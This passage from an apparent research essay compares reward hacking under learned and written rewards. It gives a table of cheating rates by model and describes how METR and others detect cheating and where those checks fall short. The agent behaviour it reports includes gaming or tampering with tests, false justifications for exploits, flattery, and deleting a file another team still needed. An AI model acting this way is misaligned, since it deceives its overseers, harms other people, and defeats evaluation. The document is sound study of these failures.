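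Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, published cheating rates for newer models in December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios use 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

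| Model | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | UA.News |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | UA.News |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | UA.News |

These rates measure how agents behave on tasks, not whether a policy exploits a learned reward model. Gray Swan also counts conduct that doesn't fool any scoring system. In one example Faisal describes, an agent freed storage space by deleting a file that another team was still using. A low rate suggests that the agent behaves well, but it doesn't show which rewards the developer used or how many exploits the policy found in training.

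The range of cheating rates, from 8.0% to 62.8% among Google's models alone, shows that a capable agent need not cheat often. An average can still hide a weakness. In Roth and colleagues' games, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solutions but exploited planted bugs in 28% of runs.

### Learned and written rewards compared

The fairest comparison would train the same policy on the same task with each kind of reward. Stiennon and colleagues came close when they compared learned reward models with ROUGE, and their results favored the learned models. However, Baldo and colleagues remark that verifiable rewards allow much longer optimization, which is an advantage for hand-written rewards.

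Written rewards are likely to resist hacking better than learned ones when a program can check the goal itself, but worse when it can check only a rough substitute. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem measures most of what people want, whereas ROUGE and the score in CoastRunners were written rewards that measured something else. Many programming tasks lie in between, because tests can show that a program fails on certain inputs but seldom that it works on all of them.

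The exploits also differ in kind. Wang and colleagues associate padding, flattery and attractive formatting with human or AI judgments, fabricated reasoning with checks on final answers, and tampering with agents that can use tools. A policy can often exploit a learned score gradually, by making its answers a little longer or more flattering at each step of training. An exploit of a test usually works or fails outright, which makes a repair easier to confirm, because a developer can rerun the old exploit and see whether it still passes. Retraining a reward model, by contrast, changes the scores of many answers at once, including some scores that were already right.

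The two kinds of exploit are partly connected. Beigi and colleagues trained a model only to game programming tests, and it also became more sycophantic. A loophole in a written reward can therefore produce behavior that people would normally blame on a learned one. There is less evidence on whether training that rewards flattery also makes a model more likely to tamper with tests.

### Which failures people notice

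Cheating on a test often leaves evidence. Hidden tests can expose a program that passes only the visible ones, and a log can show that an agent changed a file it had no reason to touch. Agents may also give reasons for what they did. MIRI quotes researcher Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes in his benchmark included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

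Finding this evidence still takes work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3. Its researchers first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores on tasks where scores were open-ended. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and earned no unusual score.

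Many of METR's other tasks had a maximum score of 1, so cheating could not produce an unusually high score, which is its most obvious sign. For these tasks, METR had another model search for suspicious behavior, but both this search and looking for unusually high scores raised a great many false alarms.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable. It extends the method of planted loopholes to realistic programming and command-line tasks. This method gives reliable counts, but only of the planted exploits. Ordinary checks can also miss a lot. A developer of Anthropic's August 2026 model wrote that normal alignment tests gave very little sign that anything was wrong with it.

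Exploits of a learned reward can be even harder to catch. A padded answer leaves no altered file, and there may be no single point at which helpful detail becomes padding. A developer who suspects a program cheated can run it on new inputs and get a definite result. The nearest equivalent for flattering advice is to ask the user months later whether it was good, and the user may still not know.
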